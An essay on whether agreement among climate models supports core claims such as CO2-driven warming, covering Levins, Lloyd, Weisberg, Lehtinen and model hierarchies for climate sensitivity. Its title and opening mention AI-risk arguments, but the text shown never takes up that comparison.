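# Agreement among climate models as support for core climate claims, and whether arguments for AI risk can gain similar support

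## Climate models, groups of models and the inference from agreement

Climate models are computer programs that calculate how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land behave over decades or centuries. Scientists often run many models, built by research centres around the world, on the same problem and tend to trust the results more when they match. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether they should, because the models have much in common and may agree for reasons that have little to do with the climate. The same worry arises when many arguments support one conclusion, such as the claim that advanced artificial intelligence poses serious risks.

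Climate modellers call a result robust when several models agree on it. Robustness in this sense means only agreement, and whether agreement gives anyone a better reason to believe the result is disputed.

### What a climate model computes

The largest and most detailed climate models are general circulation models, or GCMs. The philosopher of science Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, counted about 30 to 45 of the most complex ones. Each uses equations from classical mechanics, thermodynamics and fluid dynamics, plus one for moisture, to describe the pressure, temperature and density of the air. Similar equations, with salinity added, describe the ocean, and others cover sea ice and the land surface. Further equations track how much energy arrives as sunlight, how much heat carbon dioxide and other gases in the air absorb, and how much energy escapes to space.

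Nobody can solve such equations exactly for a whole planet, so modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid. The computer repeatedly calculates the state of each cell from its own state and its neighbours' a short time before. Lloyd gives a typical cell size of 100 to 300 kilometres on each side and 1 to 10 kilometres in depth, so a single thundercloud covers only a small part of a cell's area.

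Modellers represent processes smaller than a grid cell with a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the overall effect of the process from the large-scale quantities the model computes. For example, a cloud parameterization might use a cell's average temperature and humidity to estimate the fraction of the cell covered by cloud. Cloud formation, convection and the mixing of ocean water all need parameterizations, and all strongly affect climate. Physical theory does not determine the formulas, so two modelling centres can start from the same equations of motion and still use different formulas for clouds.

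Some of the simplifications are plainly false. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, mention a model from the Goddard Institute for Space Studies in which land was only 3.5 metres deep. This may not matter for the model's purposes. But a GCM combines well-tested physics, rougher approximations and convenient falsehoods, and any of these could affect its results.

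### Groups of models

An ensemble is a group of models, or of versions of one model, that scientists run on the same problem. The best known are multi-model ensembles. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) describes how coordinated efforts have put many GCMs through a common set of experiments. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, groups from around the world run the same specified experiments and send their results to a joint archive, as the climate scientist Gavin (2018) explains in *Model Independence Day*.

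Climate scientists call such a group an "ensemble of opportunity" because it consists of whatever models the centres happen to have built, without any overall design. Each centre submits its best attempt, so the models cluster around what modellers already think likely, and the group omits possibilities that no centre thought worth modelling.

Researchers can also make an ensemble from a single model by running it many times and slightly changing the numbers inside its parameterizations on each run, such as the rate at which cloud water turns into rain. Here the researchers choose the spread. But every version keeps the same structure, so thousands of runs cannot show what would happen if the formula for clouds had a different form, or if the model included a process it leaves out.

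A model hierarchy is a series of models, from very simple to very complex, related so that the effect of each added process is visible. An energy balance model, which tallies the energy that enters and leaves the planet but does not explicitly represent winds, continents or clouds, might be at the bottom. A GCM would be near the top. If the two agree, they do so despite being built very differently, whereas two GCMs may differ only in a few formulas.

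### Core claims and revisable estimates

Climate scientists treat some claims as settled: added carbon dioxide warms the surface, human activity has caused most of the recent warming, and further emissions will bring further warming. They do not expect the next generation of models to overturn these core climate claims.

They do expect to go on revising their estimates of how much, how fast and where. The central estimate is equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual rise in global mean surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The full rise takes a very long time because the oceans warm slowly.

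A line of algebra, of the sort an energy balance model uses, shows how a core claim can stand firm while the estimate beside it moves. Let F be the extra energy that a doubling of carbon dioxide keeps in the climate system, and let λ be the extra energy that the planet sends to space for each degree it warms. Warming stops when the two balance, that is, when F = λ × ECS, so that

ECS = F / λ.

The surface warms as long as F and λ are both positive. How much it warms depends heavily on λ, which depends on how water vapour, ice and above all clouds respond to the warming. GCMs have to parameterize clouds, so two models can agree that carbon dioxide warms the surface and still give quite different values for ECS.

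Claims about regional rainfall are also open to revision, but agreement among models can lead readers to mistake them for core claims. Pirtle and colleagues cite a study from 2007 in which 18 of 19 GCMs agreed that the American Southwest would become more arid over the following century. In the same year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the international body that assesses climate research, reported that models "are unanimous in their prediction of substantial climate warming under greenhouse gas increases". The level of agreement was nearly the same in both cases, but the warming claim also had other support. The panel added in the same sentence that the size of the warming fitted independent estimates from observed climate change and from reconstructions of past climates.

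### The inference from agreement

Climate scientists rely on agreement among models openly and often. Pirtle and colleagues conducted what they call a rough survey of six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards, including the *Journal of Climate*, *Climate Dynamics* and *Geophysical Research Letters*. They found 118 articles whose authors drew confidence in a result from models agreeing on it. These journals publish thousands of papers, so the count shows that the practice is normal, but not what share of climate research depends on it. Pirtle and colleagues criticised the literature for giving only passing attention to how independent the models were, pointing out that nobody is impressed when two very similar microscopes show the same thing on the same slide.

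The classic statement of this reasoning comes from ecology, in Levins's (1966) *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Levins argued that a model that copied nature faithfully would need perhaps a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations or make sense of the solution. So biologists simplify, but then they cannot easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He summed up this method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result that the models agree on a robust theorem, meaning that it is fairly free of the details of any single model.

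Levins's worked example was the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they can cope with a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats and compared how well each possible type of organism did in both. When conditions changed over time and the habitats differed by more than a single individual could tolerate, a mixed population did best. Another model replaced the two habitats with a continuous range of environments and gave the species a fixed total of fitness to spread over them. The best spread matched how often each environment occurred, so a more variable world favoured a broader niche. Both models looked for the optimum and ignored genetics, which could have led them to the same mistake. Levins therefore added a model with one gene in two variants, in which the rules of inheritance limit the populations that can exist.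 Enough variety in the environment broadened the niche in this model too.

He also gave an example of agreement that he did not trust, and it is the more instructive of the two. The standard equation for a population x that grows towards a ceiling K is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where r is the population's intrinsic rate of increase. From this equation one can derive that a high r leads to a smaller average population. Another biologist had derived the same result from a quite different system, with many predator and prey species and no ceiling at all. Two models agreed, then. But Levins traced both results to one feature of the mathematics: a high r speeds up a population's crash as well as its growth, something nobody had intended in defining r and which may or may not be true of real animals. A small change was enough to reverse the result. Subtract a term px for animals lost to outside predators,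 and the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which gets larger as r gets larger. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the theorem as a biological fact.

### Agreement of measurements and agreement of derivations

The most famous success of reasoning from agreement involved measurements. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin measured Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in one mole, a standard quantity of a substance. Lloyd reports that Perrin used thirteen distinct methods and that their results converged. Each method had its own possible sources of error, so it would have been an astonishing coincidence for all of them to err towards the same figure. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) call this the most celebrated argument of its type and say philosophers take it to put the reality of molecules beyond doubt.

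Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned against assuming that the same reasoning carries over to models. He argued that "robustness" covers several notions, and that people who confuse them use considerations that support one to defend another. Perrin's case is an example of measurement robustness, in which different empirical procedures arrive at the same value. A theoretical result has derivational robustness if it still holds when modellers change the assumptions from which they derive it, as with Levins's niche theorem. Woodward also distinguished inferential robustness, in which the same data support the same conclusion under different background assumptions. According to Houkes and Vaesen's summary of him in *Robust!*, inferential robustness warrants belief only if the set of assumptions is complete, and in practice nobody can complete it.

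Kuorikoski and colleagues read Woodward as holding that derivational robustness lends a conclusion no extra credence, and they disagree. They reply that if a result survives when one false assumption is replaced with another, the modeller learns that the first assumption was not producing it. This is useful to know, but it establishes less than Perrin did.

Climate ensembles fall between these cases. A GCM returns a temperature, as a thermometer does, and some climate scientists treat a set of models as separate instruments. But a GCM derives that temperature from assumptions. Lloyd thinks that agreement among models can support a claim when other evidence is in place, but concedes that many climate models are variants of one another and that this leaves little basis for the comparison with Perrin.

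### How much agreement could add

Harris and Frigg (2022), in *Climate Models and Robustness Analysis*, state a strong form of the inference, in which a hypothesis ought to count as well supported because a sufficiently diverse set of models agrees on it. Many defenders of robustness claim only incremental confirmation, which means that the evidence raises the probability of a claim, however slightly. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, illustrates this with an object that falls for one second. If a properly working radar gun reads about 10 metres per second, it becomes more probable that the object is moving at that speed. A good model of free fall that gives the same figure also raises that probability.

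The likelihood ratio measures the size of the increase. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain region will become drier, which is odds of 1 to 4. A model would show drying with probability 0.8 if the region will become drier and 0.4 if it will not. If the model shows drying, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the odds double to 2 to 4. This result confirms the claim by raising its probability from 20 to about 33 percent, although the claim is still probably false.

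Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, contrasts this incremental confirmation with absolute confirmation, which requires the probability to pass some threshold, by convention one half. He thinks that many objections to robustness would be sound if its defenders claimed absolute confirmation, but that they fail against a claim of incremental confirmation. That is a fair defence, but someone deciding whether to build a reservoir wants to know whether drying is likely, and an increase in its probability from 20 to 33 percent does not make it likely.

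Agreement from more models might raise the probability further, depending on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a second model, exactly as reliable as the first, also shows drying, and its errors are independent of the first model's. In Kuorikoski and colleagues' sense, this means that, given the truth about the region, whether one model gets it right has no bearing on whether the other does. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so the odds reach 4 to 4 and the probability is 50 percent. Ten such models all showing drying would take it above 99 percent. If the second model is instead the first under a new name, it is certain to show drying once the first has, whatever the truth, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Ten copies would leave the scientist's probability at 33 percent, the same as after the first model.

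Real climate models fall somewhere between the ten independent models and the ten copies. They come from different centres and treat clouds differently, but they share equations and working assumptions, and a mistake in a shared part could lead all of them to the same wrong answer, as the shared quirk in Levins's population equations did. We can't tell where they fall just from the number of models or how closely they agree. Positions on robustness differ on how much more probable agreement among such models is if a claim is true than if it is false, and on whether anyone is in a position to know.

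## The view that agreement supports a shared causal mechanism

Elisabeth Lloyd argues that agreement among otherwise different climate models is a reason to think that the cause they all contain, the absorption of heat by greenhouse gases, warmed the planet in the late twentieth century. Critics of using agreement as evidence worry about what the models share, but Lloyd's argument depends on their sharing this cause.

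### The causal core and its surroundings

Lloyd uses "causal core" for the cause-and-effect structure that all models of one type share while their other assumptions vary. In a greenhouse model, the core consists of the equations for how gases absorb, transfer and emit energy. A model also needs auxiliary assumptions outside the core to run, such as a formula for clouds or for the mixing of ocean water. Without its cloud formula, a GCM "blows up", as modellers put it, and produces no climate, but they can replace one cloud formula with another.

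Lloyd first set out her view in her half of Lloyd and Parker's *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009). The fullest version, which she calls model robustness, requires models that share a core, differ in their auxiliary assumptions, and agree on a result that observations support. The core and the auxiliary assumptions also need evidence of their own. When these conditions are met, Lloyd thinks scientists should become more confident that the core caused the result, which should in turn make them more confident in the models' results.

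Her example comes from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Fourteen GCMs simulated the climate of the twentieth century in 58 runs, which included the effects of greenhouse gases, particulate pollution, solar changes and volcanic eruptions. The models treated clouds differently, and some also used different strengths for these effects. All of them simulated warming late in the century. The average of the runs matched the measured average temperature well, with a rise of about 0.8°C over the century.

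Another five models, in 19 runs, simulated the same century with natural causes only. These runs also agreed with one another, but they were cooler than the measured temperatures. Anyone who relied on agreement alone would have had to trust both groups.

### Where the evidence enters

The evidence for the core comes from laboratory experiments that did not rely on climate models. In the mid-nineteenth century the physicist John Tyndall showed that carbon dioxide and certain other gases absorb heat, and later experimenters confirmed it. These experiments did not show whether the real atmosphere, with its winds, clouds and oceans, behaves enough like the gas in Tyndall's apparatus for the same cause to warm a planet, so models are needed to answer that question.

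The evidence for the auxiliary assumptions is more scattered. *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (Lloyd, 2010) gives the example of water vapour. The United States Department of Energy set up heavily instrumented sites on land and at sea, and data from these sites and from satellites showed that the values in the models were in the right range. Cloud specialists use observations to build small-scale models of individual cloud elements, then use those models to develop better parameterizations for GCMs. Data can support each of two incompatible cloud formulas, because the observations are too incomplete to decide between them.

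The evidence for the models' output is the temperature record, including its spatial pattern. Greenhouse warming should heat the surface and lower atmosphere while cooling the air above, whereas a brighter sun would produce a different pattern. Both the models and the measurements show the greenhouse pattern.

One objection is that modellers tune their models, adjusting uncertain parameters until the output fits the observations, so a match with twentieth-century temperatures may be built in. Lloyd replies by citing changes in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere, which modellers do not use when developing their models. In 2003, Ben Santer and colleagues found that the simulated change over recent decades matched the observed one well when the simulation included greenhouse gases and other human causes, but not when it included only natural causes.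 Lloyd also cites a comparison by Peter Gleckler and colleagues, who found that a model's accuracy on one variable usually does not show that it will be equally accurate on another. A model that fits both temperature and rainfall has therefore passed two tests, since passing one did not guarantee passing the other.

A 2007 study by the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl is harder to deal with. Kiehl examined 11 GCMs and found that they differed by a factor of three in the effect of aerosols, the fine particles that on balance cool the climate, and by a factor of two in climate sensitivity. They still all simulated the century's warming well, which is possible because warming depends on F/λ. If one model has twice the net heating of another but half the sensitivity, the two warm by about the same amount.

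In Lloyd and Parker, Lloyd argues that this spread supports her view, since the greenhouse core gave the right result in models that were otherwise quite different. That seems right for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but the same spread is a problem for estimating how much they warm it. If models with such different sensitivities all fit the past, the fit cannot show which sensitivity is correct.

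Lloyd compares each model to an experiment that tests the core under new conditions, and she treats the models as random draws from all the possible models of their type. The assumption of random draws is doubtful, since she says that the collections are a matter of convenience, and her 2010 paper allows that models may agree because their builders share conventions. Fourteen models from a narrow part of the range would test the core under fewer conditions than fourteen random draws would. Lloyd replies that climate scientists don't need a rich variety of models, because any variety adds some confirmation. This is plausible as a claim about incremental confirmation, but it leaves open how much more support fourteen models give than one.

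### Weisberg's robust theorem

Lloyd took the form of her argument from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who described robustness analysis in 2006 as a four-step procedure. The modeller compares several models of one phenomenon to find a result they agree on, then looks for the common structure, or core, that generates it. Next, the modeller interprets the mathematics as a claim about real things, and finally tests under what conditions the link between core and result would break. The procedure yields a robust theorem of the form "other things equal, if the core holds, the result follows". Lloyd's version for the 14 climate models is roughly that, other things equal, if greenhouse gases interact in a lawlike way with the Earth's energy budget, global mean temperature will rise.

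The theorem is a conditional, so someone could accept it and still doubt that the core holds anywhere. Weisberg therefore wrote that robustness analysis "does not confirm robust theorems". In his view, the analysis identifies hypotheses worth attention, and their support comes from what he called low-level confirmation, the evidence that the models' mathematical framework is fit to represent such systems. A modeller who has that evidence can rely on the theorem, but comparing models does not provide it.

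However, Weisberg also wrote that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a structure, it is "very likely" that the real phenomenon has a corresponding structure. Lloyd reads this as an implicit appeal to variety of evidence, the principle that several different successes support a hypothesis more than one success does. She admits that Weisberg may have meant only a variety of mathematical settings. Her own version requires each model to fit observations, which she says is what allows the collection to confirm anything.

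### The objection that comparing models adds no data

The best-known objection to this way of reasoning came from the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), they argued that Levins had proposed a way of confirming results without examining any data. Comparing two models means working out what follows from two sets of assumptions, without observing nature, so it is hard to see how anyone could learn from it what nature is like.

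Levins replied the same year in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), arguing that data do play a role, through the evidence for the models' assumptions. In the passage that Lloyd quotes, he said that the more of the plausible range the varying assumptions cover, the stronger the case that a shared conclusion depends on the constant part of the models. If there is also reason to think the constant part is true, the conclusion has strong support. Lloyd thinks the two sides were addressing different questions. Orzack and Sober were asking whether agreement supports the models' output, and she says they were probably right that it does not. Levins was talking about evidence for the models' assumptions.

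Probabilities make the objection more precise. Let R be a result, such as the warming of the twentieth century, and E the temperature record that supports it. The probability of E given R depends on thermometers and on how scientists average their readings. Deriving R from a second model doesn't change that probability, so E supports R exactly as strongly as before, as Lehtinen accepts.

In 2025 Orzack and Sober, now with Brian McLoone, pressed a stronger version, which Lehtinen reports. Suppose R follows from a certain set of assumptions, and let T be the statement that it does. T is then a truth of logic, like a theorem of arithmetic, and standard probability theory gives it a probability of 1 from the start. For any hypothesis H,

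P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H).

Learning T therefore changes no probabilities. A modeller who discovers only that R follows from another set of assumptions has conditioned on a logical truth, which adds no support for R.

### Lehtinen's two rules

Lehtinen replies that the argument holds only for someone who is logically omniscient, meaning someone who already knows everything that follows from any set of assumptions. Modellers are not, because nobody knows what the equations of a GCM imply about the next century until a computer has worked through them. The three critics had invited proposals that depart from standard probability theory, and Lehtinen offers two rules for revising beliefs about what a result depends on.

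Under the first rule, modellers should become more confident that R needs X if they derive R from a set of components that includes X and that nobody has used to derive R before. Under the second, they should become less confident of this if they derive R without X, and their confidence should drop to zero if earlier derivations within the same family of models included X.

He works the rules through on the standard model of predators and prey, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, it runs

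dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy.

Prey multiply at rate α and predators die off at rate γ. The xy terms stand for encounters, which cost prey their lives and feed the predators. The two populations cycle around the point where both rates of change are zero, which is x = γ/δ and y = α/β. Now add a poison that kills both species at a rate k. Prey multiply more slowly, at α − k, and predators die faster, at γ + k, so the point moves to

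x = (γ + k)/δ and y = (α − k)/β.

A farmer who sprays a pest may end up with more of the pest and fewer of its predators if the spray kills both. This is the Volterra principle, which is the result R in Lehtinen's notation. The core C is that more predators slow the growth of the prey, while more prey speed the growth of the predators.

The derivation also assumed that prey cannot hide (A1), that the predators' growth does not depend on how crowded they are (A2), and that the poison affects both species in proportion to their numbers (A3). These assumptions are often false, and after the first derivation, any of them might have been responsible for the result.

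Modellers later derived the principle with prey that can take cover. In the simplest case, a fixed share h of the prey is always out of reach, so β and δ are each multiplied by 1 − h. This changes both population levels, but increasing k still raises the prey level and lowers the predator level. Under Lehtinen's rules, the modeller should now drop the idea that R needs A1 (the second rule) and become more confident that R needs C (the first rule).

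A simplified example shows why. Suppose a modeller thinks that exactly one of the four components is responsible for R, and gives C a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. Ruling out A1 leaves a total of 0.8, so the remaining probabilities are scaled up in proportion to sum to 1, and C rises to 0.5. But A2 and A3 also rise, to 0.25 each, because they too were present both times. The rules raise the probability of any component that has not yet been varied, whether it is the core or a false assumption made for convenience, and Lehtinen acknowledges this about A2.

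He adds that the gain is negligible unless modellers had seriously suspected the assumption they dropped, and that it grows with the strength of their suspicion. Replacing details that nobody thought mattered adds almost nothing, however many times one does it. Adding an irrelevant claim to a model, say that the moon is made of green cheese, and deriving the result again doesn't increase support for the model either, because that claim gets no credit under the second rule. And a factor that a model can do without may still be at work in the world. Thomas Schelling's model produces racially segregated neighbourhoods from mild preferences alone, but this does not show that racist city planning played no part in segregating real ones.

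### How data reach a result indirectly

So far the modeller has learned only about the models. Lehtinen calls this non-empirical confirmation and agrees that it is not evidence about the climate. To support claims about the climate, he relies on indirect confirmation, in which data support a claim that does not itself imply the data.

Lehtinen (2017), in *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation*, borrows an example from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. The theory of continental drift implies that the climate of any place has changed over geological time and that the magnetic poles have shifted relative to the land. In the 1950s scientists found that streaks in the lava on the ocean floor pointed in different directions depending on when the lava had erupted, as the theory implies. The streaks have no direct connection with ancient climates, but they supported the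 theory and, through it, the claim about climates.

In the climate case, the temperature record supports the models' simulation of past warming. If that simulation and the models' projection of future warming both depend on the greenhouse core, the record supports the projection too. Agreement among models is evidence for both dependencies. If many models with different cloud formulas reproduce the past warming, it is more likely that the core produced the simulated warming, and if they also agree on future warming, it is more likely that the core produces that as well. Lehtinen insists that both results must be robust. If only one model had been run into the future, its projection might have come from a false assumption about clouds that played no part in its successful simulation of the past, and the temperature record would then not support the projection.

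This account is clearer than Lloyd's about what agreement itself contributes. Lehtinen points out that laboratory results, cloud data and temperature records would all support the core even if there were only one climate model, so listing such evidence does not explain what a second model adds. He also disagrees with Lloyd about the auxiliary assumptions. She counts the separate evidence for each model's cloud formula as part of the support. On his rules, once modellers have obtained the warming without a particular formula, the warming does not depend on it, so evidence for that formula cannot support the warming. Lehtinen seems right about this, but the cloud data can still serve another of Lloyd's purposes by making each model a realistic setting for testing the core.

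Lehtinen's analysis also changes how we should read Lloyd's main example, in which the most striking evidence is the contrast between models with greenhouse gases and models without them. The contrast shows that the result fails when the core is missing, while agreement among models shows that it survives when other things change. Both strengthen the link between greenhouse gases and warming, but the contrast would be useful even if only one modelling group had made it.

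Lehtinen's reply to Orzack and Sober succeeds, but only in defending a limited kind of support. He shows that a modeller who is not omniscient can learn from a new derivation, and that what the modeller learns can affect which claims existing data support. But he grants that agreement gives no direct empirical support to anything and can only redirect evidence from elsewhere, and that someone who rejects his two rules has no reason to accept the rest of his argument. The indirect support from agreement can also be lost if a later derivation produces the same warming without the core. He concludes that since the support is both incremental and indirect, "it may never be very strong".

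A further difficulty is that all the models still share some false assumptions. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to a critique by Margherita Harris, states that high confidence in a result would require showing that it is independent of every false assumption. No one has done this for a GCM. McLoone argues that a component known to be false has probability zero, which no evidence can raise, so a result cannot gain support through it. Lehtinen answers that modellers may have good background reasons to think a shared false assumption is harmless before anyone has managed to remove it, though he calls his account of such cases only a preliminary outline. His answer is sensible, but those reasons come from knowledge of physics rather than from agreement among the models.

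### Two questions about the same models

Wendy Parker, who wrote the other half of the 2009 exchange, doubts that agreement among today's models should greatly increase confidence in a prediction. She and Lloyd can both be right, because they are asking about different things.

Parker asks whether a prediction, such as a certain amount of warming by the 2090s, becomes more credible when the models agree on it. Her ideal collection of models would cover every plausible way of representing the climate, so that at least one could be expected to get the answer right, and it could include models with unrelated causes. Lloyd asks instead whether the causal story in a type of model deserves trust, and whether scientists are right to keep building on it. A collection of unrelated causal stories would be useless to her, because the success of one would not support the others. She illustrates the difference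 with measles. Exposure to the virus explains every case, but it is a poor guide to who will fall ill if most of the people exposed are immune.

Parker can therefore be right that agreement alone does not make a prediction likely, while Lloyd is right that laboratory work, observations and repeated success give good reason to trust the greenhouse type of model. But Lloyd also holds that support for the models' greenhouse core extends to their predictions. This is true of the prediction that more carbon dioxide will bring more warming, which follows from the core with few further assumptions. A prediction of a particular number of degrees also depends on clouds and aerosols. Kiehl's 11 models shared the greenhouse core but differed twofold in sensitivity, so Parker's doubts still apply to predictions of the amount of warming.

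## The view that support comes from linking simple and complex models

Some climate scientists look for agreement between GCMs and much simpler models whose workings a person can follow. They do this because adding more GCMs to the 11 that Kiehl compared would not show which climate sensitivity is right or why the models differ.

### Held's argument for a hierarchy

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, the climate scientist Isaac Held (2005) argued that people understand a complex system by relating it to simpler ones. For the climate, this requires a hierarchy of models in which each level adds one source of complexity. Held thought that his field had been poor at building such hierarchies. The biggest models kept growing, while theorists studied simple models that few people connected to the biggest ones.

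He compared this with biology, where researchers can work up from bacteria to fruit flies, mice and humans, and much of what they learn carries over because these organisms share an evolutionary history. Thousands of biologists also study the same few organisms, such as the bacterium *E. coli*, so their results accumulate. Climate modellers have no such natural series, so they have to build one from models and persuade their colleagues to study the same ones. Held thought they would succeed only with "elegant" models, which are just elaborate enough to capture one source of complexity. If a model contains a dozen unnecessary choices, other researchers will dislike some of them and build their own models.

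Held also argued on practical grounds that if modellers could test every part of a GCM separately, nobody would need to understand the whole. They can nearly do this with the code for radiation passing through clear air, which they can check against much finer calculations based on laboratory measurements. For convection, by contrast, several large field campaigns had failed to produce agreement on the right formula, so each modelling group tried out ideas and kept what worked, which Held likened to an informed random walk. GCMs developed this way differ in many respects at once. Held granted that comparing them shows which results are robust, but said that it rarely gives a satisfactory explanation of why the other results differ.

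A simpler model can make it easier to identify what causes a difference in results. Held described one by Dargan Frierson and colleagues that simulates a rotating planet with a uniform surface and no clouds. Its water vapour releases heat when it condenses but does not affect radiation. Frierson and colleagues ran the model with three different convection formulas and got three quite different bands of tropical rain. They changed nothing else, so the formulas must have caused the difference.

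### The directions in which a hierarchy can run

*A perspective on climate model hierarchies* (Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2017) points out that climate models can't all be ranked on a single scale from simple to complex, although the word "hierarchy" suggests they can. For example, one model might simulate individual storm clouds over a small flat area on a planet that does not rotate, while another might simulate the winds of a whole rotating globe with no moisture in the air. Neither model is more realistic overall.

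Climate models can be classified by how realistic they are in six respects: the equations of fluid motion, the planet's rotation, the ocean, the land surface, convection and radiation. For the land surface, the simplest option is an aquaplanet, which has no land. The next levels add simplified continents, then real continents, then ice. A modeller chooses a level for each of the six and can change one while keeping the other five fixed.

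Linking simple and complex models allows what Jeevanjee and colleagues call mechanism-denial experiments, in which the modeller removes a supposed cause to see whether the effect disappears. For example, the Arctic warms more than the rest of the planet, and a common explanation is that melting ice and snow expose darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. But the poles also warm more in an aquaplanet model with no ice. Melting may well add to the Arctic's extra warming, but extra warming can occur without it. Comparing standard GCMs could not have shown this, because they all include ice.

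A mechanism-affirmation experiment checks whether a supposed cause produces the same effect in models of different complexity. David Thompson and Elizabeth Barnes did this for a newly discovered oscillation in the weather of the Southern Hemisphere. They had proposed that it arises because storms carry heat and temperature differences feed storms, which happens even in a model with no moisture. The oscillation looked much the same in that model, a simple moist model, a full GCM and the observations.

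### Climate sensitivity, one process at a time

The core claim that added carbon dioxide warms the surface can be developed in the same way, from the simplest model in the hierarchy to more complex ones. The simplest model uses only the planet's energy budget. Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre, and the planet reflects about 30 percent of it. Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so the average square metre absorbs 1,360 × 0.7/4, or about 240 watts. A perfect radiator at temperature T emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Setting this equal to 240 gives T = 255 K, or −18°C.

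This is much colder than the surface, which averages about 288 K, because most of the heat that escapes to space comes from greenhouse gases high in the air. A simple model can treat these gases as a single layer about 5 kilometres up. Air cools with height by about 6.5 degrees per kilometre on average, so the surface should be 32.5 degrees warmer than the layer, at 287.5 K. The model is too crude for such a close match to mean much, since the height of the layer is only a representative value. The more useful result is that convection links the surface to the air above it, so if the layer warms by a degree, the surface does too.

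Now double the carbon dioxide. Detailed radiation calculations give an extra heating F of about 4 watts per square metre. If nothing changes except the temperature, λ, the extra heat that the planet sheds per degree of warming, is the slope of σT⁴:

λ = 4σT³ ≈ 3.75 watts per square metre per degree, at T = 255 K.

ECS = F/λ = 4/3.75 ≈ 1.1°C.

Jeevanjee (2023), in *Climate sensitivity from radiative-convective equilibrium*, gives this calculation and rounds the answer to 1°C, a third of the usual estimate.

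The next process to add is water vapour, a greenhouse gas that increases as the air warms. When the physicist Fritz Möller included it in his calculations in 1963, he found that the warming depended enormously on his assumptions. He concluded that the theory that carbon dioxide affects the climate had become "very questionable", as Mitchell recounts in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*. Möller had calculated the surface's energy budget but overlooked convection, which carries heat away from the surface as it warms.

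Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald solved the problem in 1967 with a model of a single column of air that represented the global average. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) credits the model's success to its combination of three features. The model linked the surface to the air above through convection, calculated radiation in detail, and held relative humidity fixed. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold. Warm air can hold more, so if the share stays the same, the amount of vapour rises with temperature. Earlier models had some of these features but never all three. Manabe and Robert Strickler's 1964 column model lacked only the fixed relative humidity, so the 1967 advance resembled the single steps that Held later recommended.

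In the 1967 model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 2.36°C with average cloud cover. Water vapour increased the warming by about 75 percent, so without this effect the warming would have been about 1.35°C. Jeevanjee's simplified modern version gives about 2°C with water vapour included. If F is 4, λ has fallen from 3.75 to about 2, because the added vapour absorbs some of the extra heat that a warmer planet emits.

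GCMs add winds, oceans and continents to the single column. *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?* (Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues, 2022) says that later models, which included the movement of heat from the equator to the poles, confirmed the single-column result. GCMs also calculate evaporation, rain and the movement of moisture instead of holding relative humidity fixed, but relative humidity has stayed roughly constant in several generations of these models.

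Clouds reflect sunlight and also trap heat, and a warmer climate can change their extent, height and thickness. GCMs represent these changes with different formulas, which cause most of the spread in their sensitivities. Suppose λ is 2 before clouds respond, so the warming is 4/2, or 2°C. If the clouds' response lowers λ by 0.6, the warming is 4/1.4, or about 2.9°C. If it lowers λ by another 0.6, the warming is 4/0.8, or 5°C. The two reductions are the same size, but the first adds 0.9°C and the second adds 2.1°C, so moderate disagreement about clouds leads to severe disagreement about warming.

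Clouds could also resist the warming. If they raised λ from 2 to 4, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 1°C instead of 2°C. Some warming would remain however large λ became. A negative λ would not produce cooling either, because the planet would lose less heat as it warmed and any small warming would keep growing. So models at every level of complexity support the claim that added carbon dioxide warms the surface, while the estimated amount of warming rises from about 1°C to 2°C and then widens into a range.

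### Whether agreement between levels is a different kind of support

Every GCM has some cloud formula, so agreement among GCMs cannot rule out a mistake that all the formulas share. The simple energy budget has no cloud formulas, winds or continents, and it still gives warming. Under Lehtinen's second rule, a result that modellers derive without an assumption does not depend on that assumption. The rule applies here to many assumptions at once.

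The simple models have false assumptions of their own. They treat the Earth as a single column of air and assume that relative humidity stays fixed, which is not guaranteed. GCMs do not make these assumptions and still project warming, so each kind of model reduces some of the most serious doubts about the other. Agreement between two GCMs reduces such doubts much less, because they usually share the same kinds of weakness.

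The simple model also shows why the result holds. A doubter would have to show that doubling carbon dioxide does not reduce the heat escaping to space, or that the air can warm while the surface does not. Scientists can investigate both physical questions without a GCM. A table showing that 30 GCMs all project warming does not identify which physical claims a doubter would need to challenge.

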